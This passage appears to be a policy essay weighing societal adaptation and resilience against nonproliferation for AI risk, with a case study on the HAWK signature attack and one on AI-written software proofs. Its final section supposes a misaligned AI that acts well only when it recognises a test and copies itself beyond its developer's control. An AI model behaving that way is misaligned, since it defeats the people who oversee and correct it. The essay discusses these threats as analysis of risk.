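In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In the September note, he calls the human bottleneck in research essential for staying in control and says that humans can lose control if self-improvement is "full". He thinks regulators should prioritize full self-improvement over limits on computing power. He welcomed the fact that OpenAI had just said fully autonomous self-improvement should wait until it is safe.

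This proposal is sensible, but it changes the argument. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms can't protect anyone from a closed loop inside one company. Someone has to notice the company closing the loop and be able to stop it.

### What it means to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Changing what a model can do, or who can get it, therefore doesn't count as adaptation.

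"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes a chain that runs from an AI system's development to its diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation can break this chain at three points. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. The paper's examples are fraudulent emails that aim to steal a company's secrets, and a gradual loss of control in which institutions hand one decision after another to AI because it seems more efficient.

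| | Fraudulent emails | Gradual loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make it harder to find employees' names and contact details | Restrict automated decisions in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defence | Train staff and flag suspicious messages | Require human oversight, audit decisions and protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files mislead the thief | Remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts |

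The three layers work well together against harm that people can repair. Suppose criminals would otherwise launch 1,000 attacks a year. Avoidance deters half of them, defence blocks 90% of the remaining 500, and remedy undoes 80% of the damage from the 50 that succeed. The remaining damage is equivalent to 10 full attacks.

Irreversible harm is different because it can't be remedied, and a single successful attempt may be enough to cause it. If any one of those 500 attempts could cause a permanent catastrophe, defenders would have to block about 99.98% of them to give society a 90% chance of getting through the year. Blocking 90%, which looks good for ordinary crime, would let about 50 attempts succeed.

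The remedy in the last column also depends on the control that people are losing in the example. A government can remove an AI from a company's board only while officials still understand what the AI is doing and can enforce their orders. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, warning that AI may create risks faster than society can respond. They say this would be especially serious if a harmful process could do permanent damage when left unchecked even briefly.

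To adapt, society has to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Adaptation can take a very long time even when the evidence is clear, as it did with smoking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls present efforts to prepare for AI "uneven and largely untested".

### The adaptation buffer

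Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that defenders should use this period to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. Defenders might repair the software that runs power grids, or stockpile protective equipment against an epidemic.

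The buffer shrinks because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, even as the best models become more expensive. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, according to Bernardi and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If a dangerous model cost $100 million to train at first and the cost kept falling at that rate, a group with $1 million could afford to train one after four years. If the cost fell tenfold every year, the group could afford it after two.

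A public release can end the buffer much sooner. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the buffer lasts six months however much training costs, because the group doesn't have to train anything. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most, so this example is the realistic one.

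Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Forecasters and testers can also identify a capability before it arrives. A six-month warning would double a six-month buffer if defenders acted on it.

Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against a takeover by AI. Criminals can misuse a capability only after it has spread to them, but a misaligned system may become dangerous as soon as it has the capability itself. In that case, people would have no time to adapt beyond whatever warning they had beforehand.

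### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience and nonproliferation need different people to act, and they fail in different ways.

| | Resilience | Nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce the harm from a capability that many people have | Keep the number of people who have it small |
| Typical measures | Repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA | Licensing models, restricting downloads, controlling exports of chips |
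| Who has to act | Thousands of firms, hospitals and public bodies | A few developers, chip makers and governments |
| Typical failure | Defenders prepare too late | A leak or a cheaper method suddenly gives many people access |
| Against a misaligned system inside one company | Limits the damage if the system gets out | Limits how many companies have such a system |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation partly because it can weaken resilience. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same models, and a single flaw will affect them all. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and defenders would have less access to AI that could find faults in their own systems.

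Toner agrees that trying to keep a fixed capability out of criminals' hands forever would be futile and oppressive. She compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains some uranium. But she supports short delays that give defenders time. She also thinks limits on the most advanced systems are more practical, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which are much harder to hide than a gaming computer.

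The two approaches conflict most directly over models that anyone can download. A hospital's security staff could use such a model to find weaknesses with no risk of a company cutting them off, but no company could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This advice is reasonable as long as the change comes before a dangerous release.

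Many other measures help in either case, such as early-warning systems, accident reporting and whistleblower protection, but governments have mostly failed to fund them.

### Two adaptations that worked

HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. Future quantum computers may break today's signatures, so NIST, the US standards agency, has been running a public contest for replacements. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on it that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

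An attacker can try to recover HAWK's secret key by solving a geometric problem in blocks, and the work grows exponentially with block size. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed that the new attack roughly halves the block size needed. Halving an exponent reduces the work to its square root, so in a simplified case an attack that had needed 2¹²⁸ steps would need about 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

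The second case is a defence that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. They said Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude first had to repair faults in some of the libraries. Ordinary testing checks a program on a sample of inputs, but a proof covers every input that its conditions allow. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

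Proofs like these used to take too much expert labor to be practical for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presents the new proofs as a sign that this is changing. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, a proof covers only the property it states, and users of a faulty library stay exposed until they install the repaired version.

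Both cases went well for reasons that had little to do with slow adoption by ordinary firms:

- The defenders got there first. Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, and it used Claude to repair the libraries, not to attack them.
- People could check the results without trusting the AI. Cryptographers could work through the attack, and a proof checker tests every step of a proof mechanically.
- The repair was cheap. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it without replacing anything, and programmers can update a library.
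- The flaw stayed the same while people worked on it. A weak signature scheme does not hide its weakness or resist its own removal.

The attack on HAWK would have been much harder to deal with five or ten years later. If governments and banks had already built HAWK into their systems, they might have needed years to replace it, and anyone who knew of the attack could have tried to forge signatures in the meantime. Slow deployment helped in this case because standards contests deliberately hold a scheme back while experts try to break it. AI companies have no comparable duty to wait before they use a new model internally.

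With a misaligned AI, defenders could lack all of these advantages. The first people to discover the fault might be those it harmed. The AI might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and similar models that defenders used to examine it might share the fault. If it copied itself beyond its developer's control, nobody could withdraw it as HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even an escaped AI needs access to something important before it can do great harm, and that secure software, financial controls and human approval would make that access harder to get. Their newsletter says that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn’t even seem particularly hard". Better defences would make an escape less dangerous, and the software proofs are a real contribution. But the defences would have to be ready before anyone builds an AI that could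 overcome today's defences. When that happens depends on how fast a few companies advance, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy does not delay it.
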